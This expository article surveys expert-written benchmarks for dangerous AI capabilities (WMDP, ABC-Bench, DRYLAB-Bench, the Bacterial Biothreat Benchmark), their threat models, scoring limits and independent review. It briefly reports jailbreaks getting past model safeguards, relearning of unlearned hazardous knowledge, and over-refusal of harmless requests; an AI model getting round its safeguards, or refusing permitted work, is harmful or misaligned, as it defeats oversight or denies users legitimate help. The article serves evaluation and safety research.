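# Expert-written benchmark questions for dangerous AI capabilities: threat models, independent review and limits

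## What the benchmarks test and who relies on them

A dangerous-capability benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks that tests whether an AI model could cause severe harm or help a person do so. Most concern biological, chemical and cyber weapons. Specialists in those fields write the questions and tasks, and a scoring rule converts the model's responses into a number. AI companies publish these scores in the documents that accompany new models, and government institutes and outside testers run similar tests.

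*BetterBench* (2024), a study of benchmark quality, uses a definition in which a benchmark combines a dataset with a metric, and a research community has adopted it as a shared way to compare methods. Developers also use the word more loosely, for question sets that nobody outside the company has seen.

### Items, answer keys and scores

An item is one question, prompt or task together with its scoring rule. The answers that the benchmark counts as correct form the answer key, and in the simplest case the score is the share of items on which the model's answer matches the key. A harmless item from school biology shows the multiple-choice format:

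Why does a bean plant die after two months in a dark cupboard?

- A. Its roots cannot take up water without light.
- B. It cannot make sugar by photosynthesis.
- C. Its leaves absorb too much oxygen.
- D. Its stem grows too thick to carry water.

The correct answer is B. A computer can mark the item by comparing one letter, so the format is cheap and easy to repeat on the next model. A model guessing at random would score about 25%.

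Without the four options, the same question becomes an open-answer item, marked against a rubric that lists what a good answer must contain. The rubric here might give one mark for explaining that photosynthesis needs light and another for adding that, without light, the plant uses up its stored food. A human marker or a second AI model has to decide whether a loosely worded answer earns the mark, and how to score an answer that includes both explanations but adds a false statement. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns in *Best Practice* (2026) that deciding to automate the marking can push evaluators towards whatever a machine scores easily. The network's members are nine countries and the European Union.

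Scores on multiple-choice and open questions are not interchangeable. *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a proposed reporting standard (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), gives the example of OpenAI's report on its o3 model. OpenAI rewrote a published multiple-choice set on laboratory protocols as open questions to make it harder and more realistic. That probably improved the test, but the result can't be compared directly with the published multiple-choice scores.

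### The vocabulary of threat and harm

Benchmark writers start from a threat model when choosing what to ask. A threat model is a structured account of who might cause harm, by what steps, and where an AI model could help them. xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025), for instance, divides weapon development into stages and names the steps at which the company's models must withhold detailed help.

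Questions taken directly from such an account would create an information hazard, a risk that comes from sharing true information. An exam on how to build a weapon, published with its answer key, would be a partial manual. Test results raise the same concern, so McCaslin and colleagues recommend that developers leave sensitive details out of public reports, give them to an independent body such as a government institute, and publish that body's statement instead. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, proposed three tiers of disclosure in *Preliminary Reporting Tiers* (2025) for the same reason.

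Public benchmarks therefore rely on proxy questions, which test less sensitive knowledge that the question writers expect to accompany hazardous knowledge. For example, an examiner could ask how a pin tumbler lock works to gauge whether someone could pick a bank's locks, without publishing instructions for doing so. The strength of this evidence depends on how closely the proxy knowledge is linked to the hazardous knowledge, and someone with legitimate expertise, such as a locksmith, would also pass.

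A locksmith's knowledge is dual-use because it serves both legitimate and harmful purposes. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024) found no standard definition of the term for AI. Some US federal rules apply it to goods with both commercial and military uses, while some writers apply it to anything that can do both good and harm. Work on these benchmarks generally uses the broader sense.

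Uplift is how much better a person does with an AI model than with other tools. In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) define harmful uplift as the marginal increase in a user's ability to cause harm beyond what conventional tools already allow. If beginners with a search engine complete 30% of a set of exercises and similar beginners with a model complete 40%, the uplift is ten percentage points. A model can contain a great deal of information and still give little uplift if people can already find that information elsewhere.

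### Four kinds of test

**Knowledge questions** show whether a model has the relevant facts. The best-known set is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP), which consists of multiple-choice proxy questions. According to *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024), a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help with an attack, but a high-scoring model may still be unable to put the pieces together in the right order.

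**Practical tasks** show whether a model can do the work. In this kind of evaluation, called agentic testing, the evaluator gives the model software tools, such as a command line or a code editor, and lets it take many steps towards a goal. Cybench, for example, is a public set of 40 professional-level hacking challenges. In biology, ABC-Bench includes tasks in which the model must program liquid-handling robots. Failure is harder to interpret than on a quiz, since a model may fail because the evaluator gave it poor tools or too little time.

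The distinction between testing knowledge and testing practice is not clear-cut. The Virology Capabilities Test contains questions about practical skills that virologists learn in the laboratory. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) classes it with applied tests, although the model only answers questions and uses no tools.

**Refusal tests** measure how often a model complies with requests it should decline. xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) reports a typical result, with a violation rate of 0.00 on plain requests and 0.01 or 0.02, depending on the version, when the user added a jailbreak (a prompt designed to get around the safeguards). A model that declined everything would score perfectly on such a test but be useless to biologists, so newer sets also include harmless requests that the model should answer. Marshall and colleagues cite OR-Bench, a comparison of 32 models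 in which those that blocked more toxic prompts also tended to reject more harmless ones.

**Trials with people** measure uplift directly. Researchers set two groups the same task, give one an AI model and the other ordinary tools such as internet search, and compare the results. No other kind of test observes what a person achieves with the model's help. Marshall and colleagues, who build refusal tests themselves, call such trials expensive, slow and ethically constrained, and conclude that the trials cannot replace tests of the model alone.

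Alongside all four, developers employ red teams, experts who probe a model freely and change tactics as they go. Red teams can find dangers that nobody thought to write a question about, but two teams rarely test in the same way, so their findings are hard to compare between models.

Safeguards can also distort the results of knowledge tests. A model that declines to answer a question usually gets no credit for it, so strong safeguards can look like ignorance. Many evaluators therefore test biological knowledge before the developer adds safeguards, according to the Frontier Model Forum's December 2024 taxonomy. Not every report makes clear whether safeguards were on. McCaslin and colleagues point to model reports that give results only with safeguards on, which can make a model look less dangerous than it would be if someone found a working jailbreak.

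### From private tests to specialised public sets

In 2023, most testing took place inside AI laboratories. Li and colleagues describe these evaluations as private, manual and highly specific. They objected that outside researchers could neither study the tests nor use them to develop safeguards, and that each test covered only a handful of routes to harm, so a reassuring result was little evidence about the others. The Center for AI Safety's *Measuring and Reducing Hazardous Knowledge in LLMs*, a newsletter that announced WMDP in 2024, makes the same case.

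The Frontier Model Forum's taxonomy ends with an incomplete list of publicly disclosed biological evaluations, which gives a rough idea of how quickly the use of benchmarks grew. Two of the three entries for 2023 are red-team exercises, and the third is a benchmark of bioinformatics skill. Eleven of the fifteen entries for 2024 used benchmarks.

WMDP came out in March 2024. The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, and the data company Scale AI led a consortium of academics and consultants that spent more than $200,000 on it. From the start, Li and colleagues wanted it both to measure what models know and to serve as a public benchmark for "unlearning", the removal of hazardous knowledge from a model after training. The launch version had 4,157 questions. The version in current use has 3,668 (1,273 in biology, 1,987 in cybersecurity and 408 in chemistry), according to *ICCU* (2026),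 a paper on unlearning.

Later sets are narrower and mostly biological. They focus on particular skills, particular organisms or the model's willingness to help, rather than on general knowledge. xAI was using the Virology Capabilities Test by August 2025. The Frontier Model Forum's *Grant-Making to Address AI-Bio Risk Challenges* described a collection of about 1,000 prompts on bacterial threats, which could be released only after an information hazard review. Two refusal sets followed in 2026: BioTIER, with 542 prompts, and BioSecBench-Refusal, which mixes 61 routine research tasks with 46 that conceal a hazard.

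### Who uses the scores

Developers are the heaviest users. They publish benchmark results in model reports, also called system cards, to support claims about how dangerous a model is. A low score on a hard test can help to "rule out" a capability, and a high one can help to "rule it in". Developers usually state the conclusion as a category, and they have to use judgement to get from a set of scores to that category. In the reports that Marshall and colleagues surveyed in mid-2026, OpenAI rated GPT-5.5 "High" for biological and chemical capability. Google DeepMind placed Gemini 3 Pro below its critical level for weapons of mass destruction but at the "alert threshold" beneath it. Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.8 could plausibly help people with basic technical training towards known biological weapons but had not reached the next level, which concerns experts and novel weapons.

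Governments also test models. The American and British AI institutes jointly examined OpenAI's o1 before its release in 2024, using benchmarks and red-teaming. They have since turned to testing methods. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a January 2026 notice from the US standards agency, introduced draft guidance based partly on the agency's experience testing frontier models with American developers. The international network's July 2026 document is for outside assessors, most of whom will run benchmarks that other people wrote. It advises them to inspect items by hand where they can and to record what each benchmark claims to measure before relying on it.

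The scores matter most where they are used in a safety framework, which is a developer's policy for recognising and responding to severe risks. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* traces the idea to 2023, when METR, a nonprofit evaluator, proposed it and the first such policy went into trial that September. METR counts twelve developers with such a policy. Under these policies, if tests show that a model has reached a certain capability, certain safeguards must be in place.

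The "if" is seldom a benchmark score. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria from established risk management, and the median total was 18%. Eight of the twelve companies scored 10% or less on numerical thresholds for capability. A typical framework uses the term "meaningful uplift" without specifying how much uplift that is.

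xAI, the developer of the Grok models, did publish a number. Its framework of August 2025 allowed the company to deploy a system only if the system answered fewer than one in 20 restricted queries on an internal benchmark of biology and chemistry questions, which xAI had built with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), the December revision, kept the limit. On a set of 200 restricted queries it would permit nine answers.

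This limit depends on refusals, so a model with expert knowledge of pathogens could meet it as easily as an ignorant one if it declined to share what it knew. The limit also treats all restricted queries alike, although one detailed answer to a dangerous question might matter more than eight vague answers. Outsiders could not check compliance because the benchmark was private. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* criticizes xAI for not saying whether it met its own limit, and argues that compliance would be little evidence of safety anyway. Compliance does seem to be weak evidence, but a numerical limit is still easier to dispute than a standard such as "meaningful uplift".

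xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), in force from 30 June, drops both the one-in-20 limit and the names of the public benchmarks that earlier versions listed. Under it, the company "may utilize public and internal benchmarks". Stelling and colleagues had already noticed that other frameworks became vaguer when revised, and objected that without a log of changes and reasons, an outsider cannot tell a sensible update from a weakened commitment. The wording now also matters legally, because developers that sign the EU's code of practice must supply their frameworks to the EU's AI Office, and California's SB 53 provides for fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own framework. It is still unclear what would count as a violation, but a regulator with access to the test results could at least have checked an answer rate against the one-in-20 limit.

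## Choosing what to test from a threat model

A few thousand questions can cover only a small part of biology, computing and chemistry, so benchmark writers have to decide which knowledge would matter to an attacker. For WMDP, academics and technical consultants first described how someone might develop a biological, cyber or chemical weapon with a model's help. They then wrote questions about what that person would need to know. The score will not reflect anything these threat models leave out.

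### WMDP's three threat models

Li and colleagues divide the development of a biological weapon into ideation, a repeating cycle of design, build, test and learn, and finally release. The cycle is ordinary engineering practice, and a company would use it to develop a better baker's yeast. They concentrate on agents that could spread from person to person and start a pandemic, and give less attention to lethal agents that do not spread. They expect most of the new risk to come from advances in bioengineering that make potential pandemic agents easier to obtain or modify.

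The questions cover these stages unevenly, partly on purpose. Ideation, build, test and learn all have question areas. For release, the writers relied on questions about the history of biological weapons and added none about releasing pandemic agents, because such questions could help an attacker. They define the design stage but list no question area for it. This may also be deliberate, since they say a public benchmark cannot list every sensitive area of biology.

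The cyber threat model has four stages: reconnaissance, weaponization and vulnerability discovery, exploitation, and post-exploitation. The writers put most of their effort into weaponization and vulnerability discovery. They explain that finding a flaw in a valuable target and writing code to exploit it can take skilled people years, but once someone has packaged the result, much less skilled attackers can use it. An AI model that helped at this stage could therefore change the threat more than one that helped elsewhere. The other stages have far fewer questions. Of the 2,225 cyber questions in the launch version, 272 concerned exploitation and 182 post-exploitation. In the current version, only 20 of 1,987 concern reconnaissance.

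For chemistry, the stages are procurement, synthesis, purification and validation, transport, and deployment. Of the 412 chemistry questions at launch, 130 tested general knowledge not tied to any stage, 78 covered synthesis, 20 covered purification, and 15 were in the category that includes covert transport.

These counts matter because the usual WMDP score is a plain average over questions. At launch, a model that got every purification question wrong would have lost about five percentage points in chemistry, even though the threat model treats purification as a step an attacker has to complete. The score also does not show at which step in the threat model's sequence a model would fail.

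A more basic objection is that knowledge may be the wrong thing to test, because the real obstacle for most attackers is getting materials and equipment. Li and colleagues give three replies for biology:

- Automated laboratories, outsourcing and amateur biology may make materials and equipment easier to get. This is a forecast, and it justifies testing knowledge as a precaution more than as a measure of present risk.
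- Some knowledge helps people get around the obstacles to obtaining supplies. This seems to be their best reply, because it means that knowledge and access are not separate problems.
- Knowing about a more dangerous weapon raises the expected harm even if other obstacles remain. That is true only if those obstacles stop some attackers and not all of them. For someone who can't get the equipment at all, the extra knowledge changes nothing.

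### Precursors, neighbours and components

Even with a list of areas, the writers could not ask about the most dangerous knowledge in each. When announcing the benchmark, Li and colleagues sorted knowledge by traffic-light colour. Green is general knowledge that a model should keep, red is directly hazardous knowledge, and yellow is specialist knowledge in between. All the public questions are yellow, in the hope that a model's yellow score indicates how much red knowledge it has.

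The writers looked for yellow knowledge related to red knowledge in one of three ways. As a harmless example, suppose a bakery keeps its croissant recipe secret, and an examiner wants to find out, without printing the recipe in the exam, whether a rival could make the same croissants.

- A **precursor** is knowledge that the secret builds on, such as how to make a yeast dough.
- A **neighbour** is knowledge close to the secret in the same subject, such as how to make puff pastry.
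- A **component** is one part of the secret, such as how to fold butter into dough.

WMDP illustrates precursors with biology, where published research can lead towards more hazardous work. It illustrates neighbours with chemistry, where questions on a single topic range from harmless to highly sensitive, and the question writers collected those near the boundary. Its example of components is from cybersecurity, because a cyberweapon has several parts that a writer can ask about separately.

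Some of the three kinds give better evidence than others. Failure on a precursor or a component is informative, because a baker who can't make yeast dough or fold in butter can't make croissants. Failure on a neighbour is less informative, since many people could learn to make croissants without ever making puff pastry. Passing on any of the three proves little, because a baker might make excellent dough and still not know the secret recipe.

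Li and colleagues also preferred offensive knowledge to defensive knowledge because the benchmark's other purpose was unlearning. If developers delete from a model whatever the questions cover, questions about biosafety procedures would lead them to delete knowledge that keeps laboratories safe. The preference suits measurement less well, because an attacker also needs ordinary skills, which a set that favours offensive knowledge tests less thoroughly.

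It is also unclear how cleanly the two kinds of knowledge separate inside a model. When Li and colleagues applied their first unlearning method to Zephyr-7B, a small open model, its score on a general test of college biology fell only from 65.3% to 64.6%. But its score on a general virology test fell from 52.4% to 22.9%, which is no better than guessing. Either the method was too imprecise, as the researchers suggest, or hazardous virology overlaps heavily with introductory virology. They concede that most cybersecurity knowledge is useful to both attackers and defenders, and think the biology questions may be the most useful ones for unlearning.

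### What a low score and a high score imply

Li and colleagues treat a low score as reassuring but do not treat a high score as proof of danger. The argument about low scores needs three premises:

1. An attacker who relies on a model needs it to supply certain knowledge.
2. WMDP's questions track that knowledge, so a model that fails them probably doesn't have it.
3. A wrong answer means that the knowledge is missing, and not that the model is withholding it or that the test failed to draw it out.

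The main evidence for the link between the questions and hazardous knowledge comes from 122 biology questions that the writers removed from the public set as too sensitive. Li and colleagues tested Zephyr-7B on these questions before and after unlearning. Both times, the model was about as accurate on them as on the public questions. Li and colleagues conclude that the public set is a reasonable proxy for hazardous knowledge.

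This evidence is useful but narrow, because it concerns one small model and one subject. The private questions came from the same writing process as the public ones, so they share a format and probably many sources. The researchers say the experiment demonstrates that models with lower scores are less capable of malicious use. That claim goes further than the data, because they compared only answers to multiple-choice questions and did not measure misuse.

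A model that answers a question wrongly may still hold knowledge that an attacker could extract. Li and colleagues tried several ways of recovering knowledge after unlearning. Linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activity, did only slightly better than chance. They also ran an automated jailbreak on one modified biology question and one modified cybersecurity question. It drew answers from the original model in fewer than 50 steps, but the unlearned model still produced gibberish after 2,500.

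An unlearned model recovered its cyber score after further training on cybersecurity text. Unlearning may therefore leave a real gap in the model's knowledge for an attacker who can use it only through a company's service, but an attacker who has downloaded the model may be able to train the knowledge back in. These experiments tested models that once had the knowledge. A low score should be more reliable if the model never learned the material.

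The premise about needing the model to supply knowledge is now the most outdated. In the WMDP tests, each model chose an answer from A to D without tools. A model with web search can look up facts it doesn't know, so its score without search is a poorer guide to what it can tell a user.

The argument about low scores applies only to models that score low. When WMDP came out, OpenAI's GPT-4 had already reached 81.6% in biology, 59.7% in chemistry and 51.8% in cybersecurity. The biology questions therefore offered little of this reassurance about the strongest models, even at launch.

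The claim about high scores is easier to defend. Many of the biology questions came from open-access papers that were probably in the models' training data, so a model might have memorised an answer without understanding it. The questions also don't show whether a model would give a user the information in a helpful form at the right time. Most importantly, a high-scoring model may lack the reasoning ability to combine the facts it can recall.

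This last point depends on what models can do, and they can now do much more. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) gave eight models software tools and set them three practical biology tasks, each with many steps. Biologists with a PhD or equivalent industry experience attempted the same tasks, with up to five hours for each. Their average scores were between 0.20 and 0.33 out of 1, and every model that answered beat the median expert. In a laboratory follow-up, a robot following instructions written by OpenAI's o4-mini carried out a standard procedure successfully in all three attempts. A human assistant passed error messages back to the model but did not correct its work.

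A high WMDP score still does not show that a model is dangerous, but evaluators can no longer assume that a model with the right facts will be unable to use them. The models tested on ABC-Bench did worst on the task with no published procedure, so some gap between knowing the facts and using them remains. Evaluators have to measure that gap directly, which WMDP was never meant to do.

### Chains, past attacks and policy documents

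Liu and colleagues set out seven principles for benchmarks like ABC-Bench, which comes mainly from SecureBio. Several concern how to run the test, such as using reproducible scoring and describing the human baseline precisely. The rest concern what to test. Tasks should measure dual-use abilities while minimizing information hazards, and together they should cover diverse skills. Ideally, they should also correspond to successive steps on a path to harm, so that an evaluator can estimate whether a model could complete the whole path.

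A benchmark that reports only a model's average score across steps can make the model look far more capable of completing a whole project than it is. Suppose a project has five steps, and a model succeeds 90% of the time at four of them and 10% of the time at the fifth. Its average is 74%, but if the steps are independent, its chance of completing all five is under 7%. That second figure can understate how much the model helps a person who already knows how to do the fifth step, because that person needs help only with the other four.

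Liu and colleagues also want threat models to draw on past attempts at bioterrorism and on abilities that new technology may create. Past attempts show where real people got stuck, which experts might otherwise have to guess. But these attempts are a small and unusual sample, and they happened before anyone had a capable model to ask, which is presumably why the principle also covers new abilities.

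The principles are hard to satisfy together. Liu and colleagues prefer to have a computer score the finished work, but some steps towards a weapon leave no file that a computer can check. They acknowledge that their three tasks do not cover every step and leave the rest to future work.

For *DRYLAB-Bench*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) drew eight categories of biological risk from the Biological Weapons Convention, World Health Organization documents, two US executive orders and the EU's AI Act. Two computational biologists then led the writing of design scenarios in these categories, with help from language models. They kept a scenario only if good laboratory measurements already existed to score the answers against. Another expert checked the scenarios, and 30 made it into the benchmark.

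Starting from public documents lets outsiders look up the sources and argue about whether the categories follow from them, which is harder when the starting point is a private conversation among experts. But a policy document usually names a concern but not who might act on it, by what steps, or where a model would make a difference. DRYLAB-Bench therefore lists feared outcomes, whereas WMDP has a sequence of stages.

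The rule about existing measurements also shaped the coverage. The two largest categories have six scenarios each, while agriculture and ecology has one. The overall score weights every scenario equally, so the two largest categories together make up 40% of it, while agriculture and ecology makes up about 3%. These shares depend heavily on which experiments other scientists had already done and are not an estimate of how much each risk matters.

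Wang and colleagues object that WMDP tests whether a model has hazardous information but not whether it can apply it, and that only one of ABC-Bench's three tasks addresses dual-use concerns. Liu and colleagues would presumably answer that all three tasks belong because each is a step on the same path, and an attacker has to complete the routine steps as well as the dangerous ones.

The disagreement is about what a benchmark is for. Estimating how far a model could help someone progress towards a weapon requires questions on routine laboratory work. Those questions make it harder to detect unusually hazardous skill, since any good laboratory assistant could answer them. WMDP doesn't fit either purpose neatly, because it takes its areas from a chain of stages, as Liu and colleagues recommend, but gives priority to questions that are offensive in nature.

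### Who checks the threat model

A mistake in the threat model can affect every question based on it, and reviewers who check questions one at a time will not notice a stage that nobody wrote about. WMDP's review was of this kind, with at least two experts from different organisations checking each question. The independent expert on DRYLAB-Bench also checked whether each scenario was scientifically sound and correctly numbered, not whether the eight categories were the right ones.

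Li and colleagues report that they discussed the biology areas of their threat model with outside biosecurity experts while drawing them up. This kind of consultation is worth doing, but it doesn't replace a review of the finished threat model, because a consulted expert may see only part of the work and the writers are free to ignore the advice.

Stelling and colleagues apply this distinction in their review of twelve developers' safety frameworks. One of their criteria asks whether independent third parties with relevant expertise have reviewed the company's risk models, their term for threat models. By review they mean that the outsiders are accountable for the opinions they give on the final version. A company can also earn credit by explaining why it relied on internal experts. The scores were low:

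| Score for outside validation of risk models | Developers |
|---|---|
| 50% | Anthropic, G42, xAI |
| 25% | Amazon, Meta, OpenAI |
| 10% | Microsoft |
| 0% | Cohere, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, NVIDIA |

Even the scores of 50% are based on fairly little evidence. Anthropic earned its score for saying that it expects independent validation of its security threat modelling, which concerns attacks on the company's own systems. Its policy did not mention outside validation for its main risk areas, such as biological weapons. xAI earned its score by naming four organisations that helped it identify the critical steps in developing biological and chemical weapons: SecureBio, NIST, the research institute RAND and EBRC, an engineering biology consortium. Stelling and colleagues state that none of them formally verified the result. A score of 50% looks generous for well-documented consultation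 under the criterion's definition. Amazon's 25% reflects a general commitment to work with governments, outside experts and other companies on threat modelling.

The scores cover only what companies have promised in their published frameworks, so a company that scored zero may still have had its threat models reviewed in private. Anthropic's score applies to a policy from May 2025 that the company has since replaced. The reviewers work for SaferAI, which, as they disclose, helped write G42's framework.

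Independent outsiders may be hard to find because the field is small. SecureBio staff helped to write WMDP and led the work on ABC-Bench, and SecureBio also advised xAI on its critical steps. The xAI framework that Stelling and colleagues graded describes the development of a biological weapon in almost the same words as the WMDP paper, one of whose authors was at xAI. The shared description may well be sound, but if one document borrowed from the other, or both used the same source, their agreement is not independent evidence for it.

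Publishing a threat model at least lets outsiders look for mistakes in it. Of the twelve developers, only Meta and xAI had published concrete threat scenarios or causal pathways. The three benchmarks do better, since each publishes its stages, principles or categories. But only a reviewer with confidential access to the material WMDP deliberately omitted could judge whether those omissions were right, because its writers had good reason not to describe them in detail.

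## From threat model to finished prompts: the Bacterial Biothreat Benchmark

Three papers from December 2025 describe the Bacterial Biothreat Benchmark (B3), from its threat model to its first results. B3 consists of 1,010 open-ended prompts about bacterial weapons. Developers at the companies Nemesys Insights and Frontier Design Group built it to try out a general method, the Biothreat Benchmark Generation framework. They started with bacteria and hope to cover viruses and other agents later.

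### Complaints about earlier benchmarks

Ackerman, Behlendorf and colleagues (2025), in *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models I*, make three criticisms of earlier benchmarks, including WMDP, which they consider the most directly relevant of these.

They say that earlier benchmarks collect separate questions on many topics, which hides how the questions relate to one another. A model might get 75% of the questions wrong, while the 25% it gets right add up to fairly complete instructions for one task. Its low score would look reassuring, but the model could help someone finish that task. Questions can also overlap. If twenty of them depend on the same skill, a model that acquires the skill gains twenty marks for one improvement.

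This is only partly fair to WMDP, whose writers did work from a sequence of stages, although its usual score averages across them. Some other question sets did the same. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), published four months before the B3 papers, describes a set that OpenAI built with the consultancy Gryphon Scientific around five stages, from ideation to release.

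The developers also criticise benchmarks for treating all attackers alike. A state weapons programme might ask about cutting-edge techniques, while a small group of extremists would ask basic questions, and an answer that helps one may be useless to the other. Ackerman and colleagues think WMDP concentrates on sophisticated attackers. They want more attention to unskilled ones, who are more likely to attempt an attack, have more to gain from a model's help and can still do a lot of harm.

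This seems fair to WMDP's biology questions, which focus on pandemic agents, but less fair to its cyber questions, which favour the stage where experts' work becomes usable by much less skilled people. But WMDP doesn't give separate scores for different kinds of attacker in either subject. The B3 developers acknowledge that testing for beginner attackers also has a drawback, because harmless beginners ask many of the same questions, which makes it harder to say which answers are dangerous.

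They also object that benchmarks leave out steps that require little or no biology, such as choosing a target and avoiding detection. WMDP's biology questions do mostly leave these out, partly on purpose. The B3 developers had less reason to omit them, since they share their detailed task list only with vetted users.

### Why a total cannot rank two models

To show what can be missed when questions aren't grouped, Ackerman and colleagues imagine two models that each answer 100 questions. The first gets 40 right and the second gets 50, so the second looks more dangerous. They then sort the questions into ten groups of ten. The first model got four right in every group, while the second got all ten right in five groups and none in the other five.

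In their version, each group measures a different aspect of risk. The 50-point model has the higher total, but all its right answers are in groups about accuracy and novelty. It gets nothing right in the groups about potential damage or uplift, which are probably the aspects that matter most.

The example also works if each group is a step towards a harmful goal, which is closer to B3's own structure. If the steps are independent, their chances multiply, as in the five-step project in the previous section. If the model's chance of success at each step is also equal to its score for that group, the 40-point model has a 0.4^10, or about 0.0001, chance of completing all ten.

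| | 40-point model | 50-point model |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers out of 100 | 40 | 50 |
| Chance of getting through all ten steps | About 1 in 10,000 | None |
| Chance of getting through the five steps where the 50-point model does well | About 1 in 100 | Certain |

An attacker who needed help with everything would be slightly better off with the 40-point model, though neither would be much use. An attacker who could already manage the five steps that the 50-point model fails would be far better off with the 50-point model. Which model helps more depends on what the attacker already knows, which the total score doesn't reflect. Ten separate scores would show the difference between the models, but someone would still have to decide which kind of attacker to worry about.

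In *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, RAND researchers Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) analyzed individual questions in real benchmarks, not just total scores. They used item response theory, a statistical method that estimates each question's difficulty and each model's ability from the pattern of right and wrong answers. They found that evaluators no longer learn anything new from many tasks, and that recent gains came mostly on difficult tasks that may be relevant to real-world risk. An average over all the tasks would tend to make those gains look small.

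### Nine categories, 27 elements and 117 tasks

B3 keeps the links between its prompts by arranging everything in a hierarchy with five levels. A gardener who wants to win a prize for tomatoes at a village show can serve as a harmless example:

- **Category**, a broad area of activity: growing the plants.
- **Element**, one part of a category: raising seedlings indoors.
- **Task**, a specific activity within an element: choosing a compost.
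- **Query**, a question someone might ask in order to complete the task: Which composts suit tomato seedlings?
- **Prompt**, the exact wording that goes to the model: "List three composts for tomato seedlings and explain which one drains best."

One query may need several prompts. Because each prompt traces back to a task, an evaluator can add up the results at any level. If a new technology changes how people do one task, the developers can revise that part without changing the rest.

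The team drafted the categories and elements from its own earlier work and published research. It then asked ten biosecurity experts what was missing or wrong. The experts' current and former employers included the White House science office, the FBI's weapons of mass destruction directorate and a university institute of microbiology. Their comments led to a final set of nine categories and 27 elements. The experts also persuaded the team that a single chain of steps was too simple, because an attacker may go back to an earlier step or take a different route. The team therefore calls the result a schema.

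The same ten experts then listed the tasks within each element. The team asked them to include only tasks that were specific to biological weapons, rather than common to many kinds of terrorism, and that would still be necessary in five years. After the team merged duplicates, 117 tasks remained.

The experts gave each task four labels:

- **Necessity:** whether the task is essential to success or merely makes success more likely.
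- **Context:** whether the task always applies, or only for certain bacteria, objectives or routes.
- **Type:** whether the task is technical, operational or a mixture of both.
- **Potential for AI help:** how much the expert thinks a language model could help, from none to extensive.

The necessity label should be especially useful for interpreting results, because an attacker can skip an optional task but has to find another way to do an essential one if the model can't help. Surprisingly, none of the labels records how much skill an attacker would need, although the team criticises other benchmarks for treating all attackers alike. The team relied instead on its choice of query writers to account for differences in skill.

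Ackerman and colleagues say the ten experts both contributed to the schema and validated it. Because the experts were partly judging their own work, this is closer to the consultation described in the previous section than to independent review. The team does invite other specialists to criticise the published categories.

### Queries from experts and non-experts

Seven experts and eight non-experts wrote the queries. The non-experts were graduate students or people of similar ability, with little or no technical background in biology. The team included them to imitate attackers without much expertise. An expert might not think of the questions such attackers would ask, just as a professional horticulturist might never wonder how deep to plant a tomato seed.

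The non-experts are still an imperfect substitute for unskilled attackers. The three whose backgrounds the team describes came from a research centre on existential risk and from degree programmes in terrorism studies. They probably knew less biology than the experts but were better than most people at framing a research question.

Each task went to at least three writers, including at least one expert. Tasks where AI had extensive potential to help went to five writers, including at least two experts. The team suggested that each writer produce five to 15 queries per task and often supplied hints to get them started. Queries had to be realistic, necessary for the task and not specific to one bacterium. The writers produced 2,991 queries, about 26 per task.

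The team then reduced these queries to 1,361. They deleted queries that made no sense or that anyone could easily answer without AI, merged duplicate queries, and reworded some for clarity or accuracy. They set aside questions about terrorism in general for possible use in other benchmarks, and kept some very specific queries for the next stage because they already read like prompts.

| Category | Tasks | Usable queries |
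|---|---|---|
| Deciding on a biological weapon | 15 | 181 |
| Target selection | 7 | 91 |
| Choice of bacterium | 8 | 133 |
| Acquisition | 24 | 279 |
| Production | 20 | 268 |
| Weaponization | 10 | 113 |
| Delivery and execution | 15 | 171 |
| Attack enhancement | 5 | 30 |
| Operational security | 13 | 95 |
| **Total** | **117** | **1,361** |

These rules removed general questions about terrorism, although someone planning an attack would need answers to those too. This narrows the coverage of non-biological steps, which the team had criticised others for ignoring. Operational security ended up with about seven queries per task, compared with about 17 for the choice of bacterium. The number of queries also partly reflects where the experts already expected AI to help, because those tasks had more writers.

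### From 7,000 candidates to 1,010 prompts

*Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models II* (Ackerman, Kallenborn and colleagues, 2025) describes how the team turned queries into prompts. The team collected more than 7,000 candidate prompts from web-based prompt writing, red-teaming and existing benchmarks.

Ackerman and colleagues planned to have prompt writers work systematically from the queries, with incentives for writing good test items. In the red-teaming exercise, people with different levels of skill would play attackers in a series of scenarios. The team hoped this would produce prompts that involved several tasks, which writers working through a list might miss. Reusing prompts from existing benchmarks would save effort, but models may already have been trained on them.

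The team removed duplicates, tested whether the remaining candidates could reveal uplift, and carried out general quality control. About one candidate in seven survived.

The test for uplift is the most distinctive of these filters. Ackerman, Wilson and colleagues (2025), in *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models III*, object that existing benchmarks almost always check whether a model's answer is right, not whether the model is more useful than other sources. This criticism applies to WMDP. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) cites earlier studies in which GPT-4 answered most WMDP questions correctly, while a range of models gave people no significant advantage over the internet alone.

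For B3, the team checked each candidate with traditional search tools and discarded those that the tools could easily answer. A question about when to sow tomatoes would fail this test, while a request for a feeding plan for a particular greenhouse might pass. Ackerman and colleagues record four reasons for keeping a prompt:

- The information might not be on the web at all.
- Answering required analysis that went beyond simple searches.
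- The information was probably available, but finding all of it would take a long time, possibly several hours.
- Traditional search gave an inaccurate answer.

Some of these reasons are stronger evidence of danger than others. A model that supplies information unavailable elsewhere may remove a real obstacle, but saving someone several hours of searching is only a convenience. An inaccurate search result could also reflect the searcher's skill.

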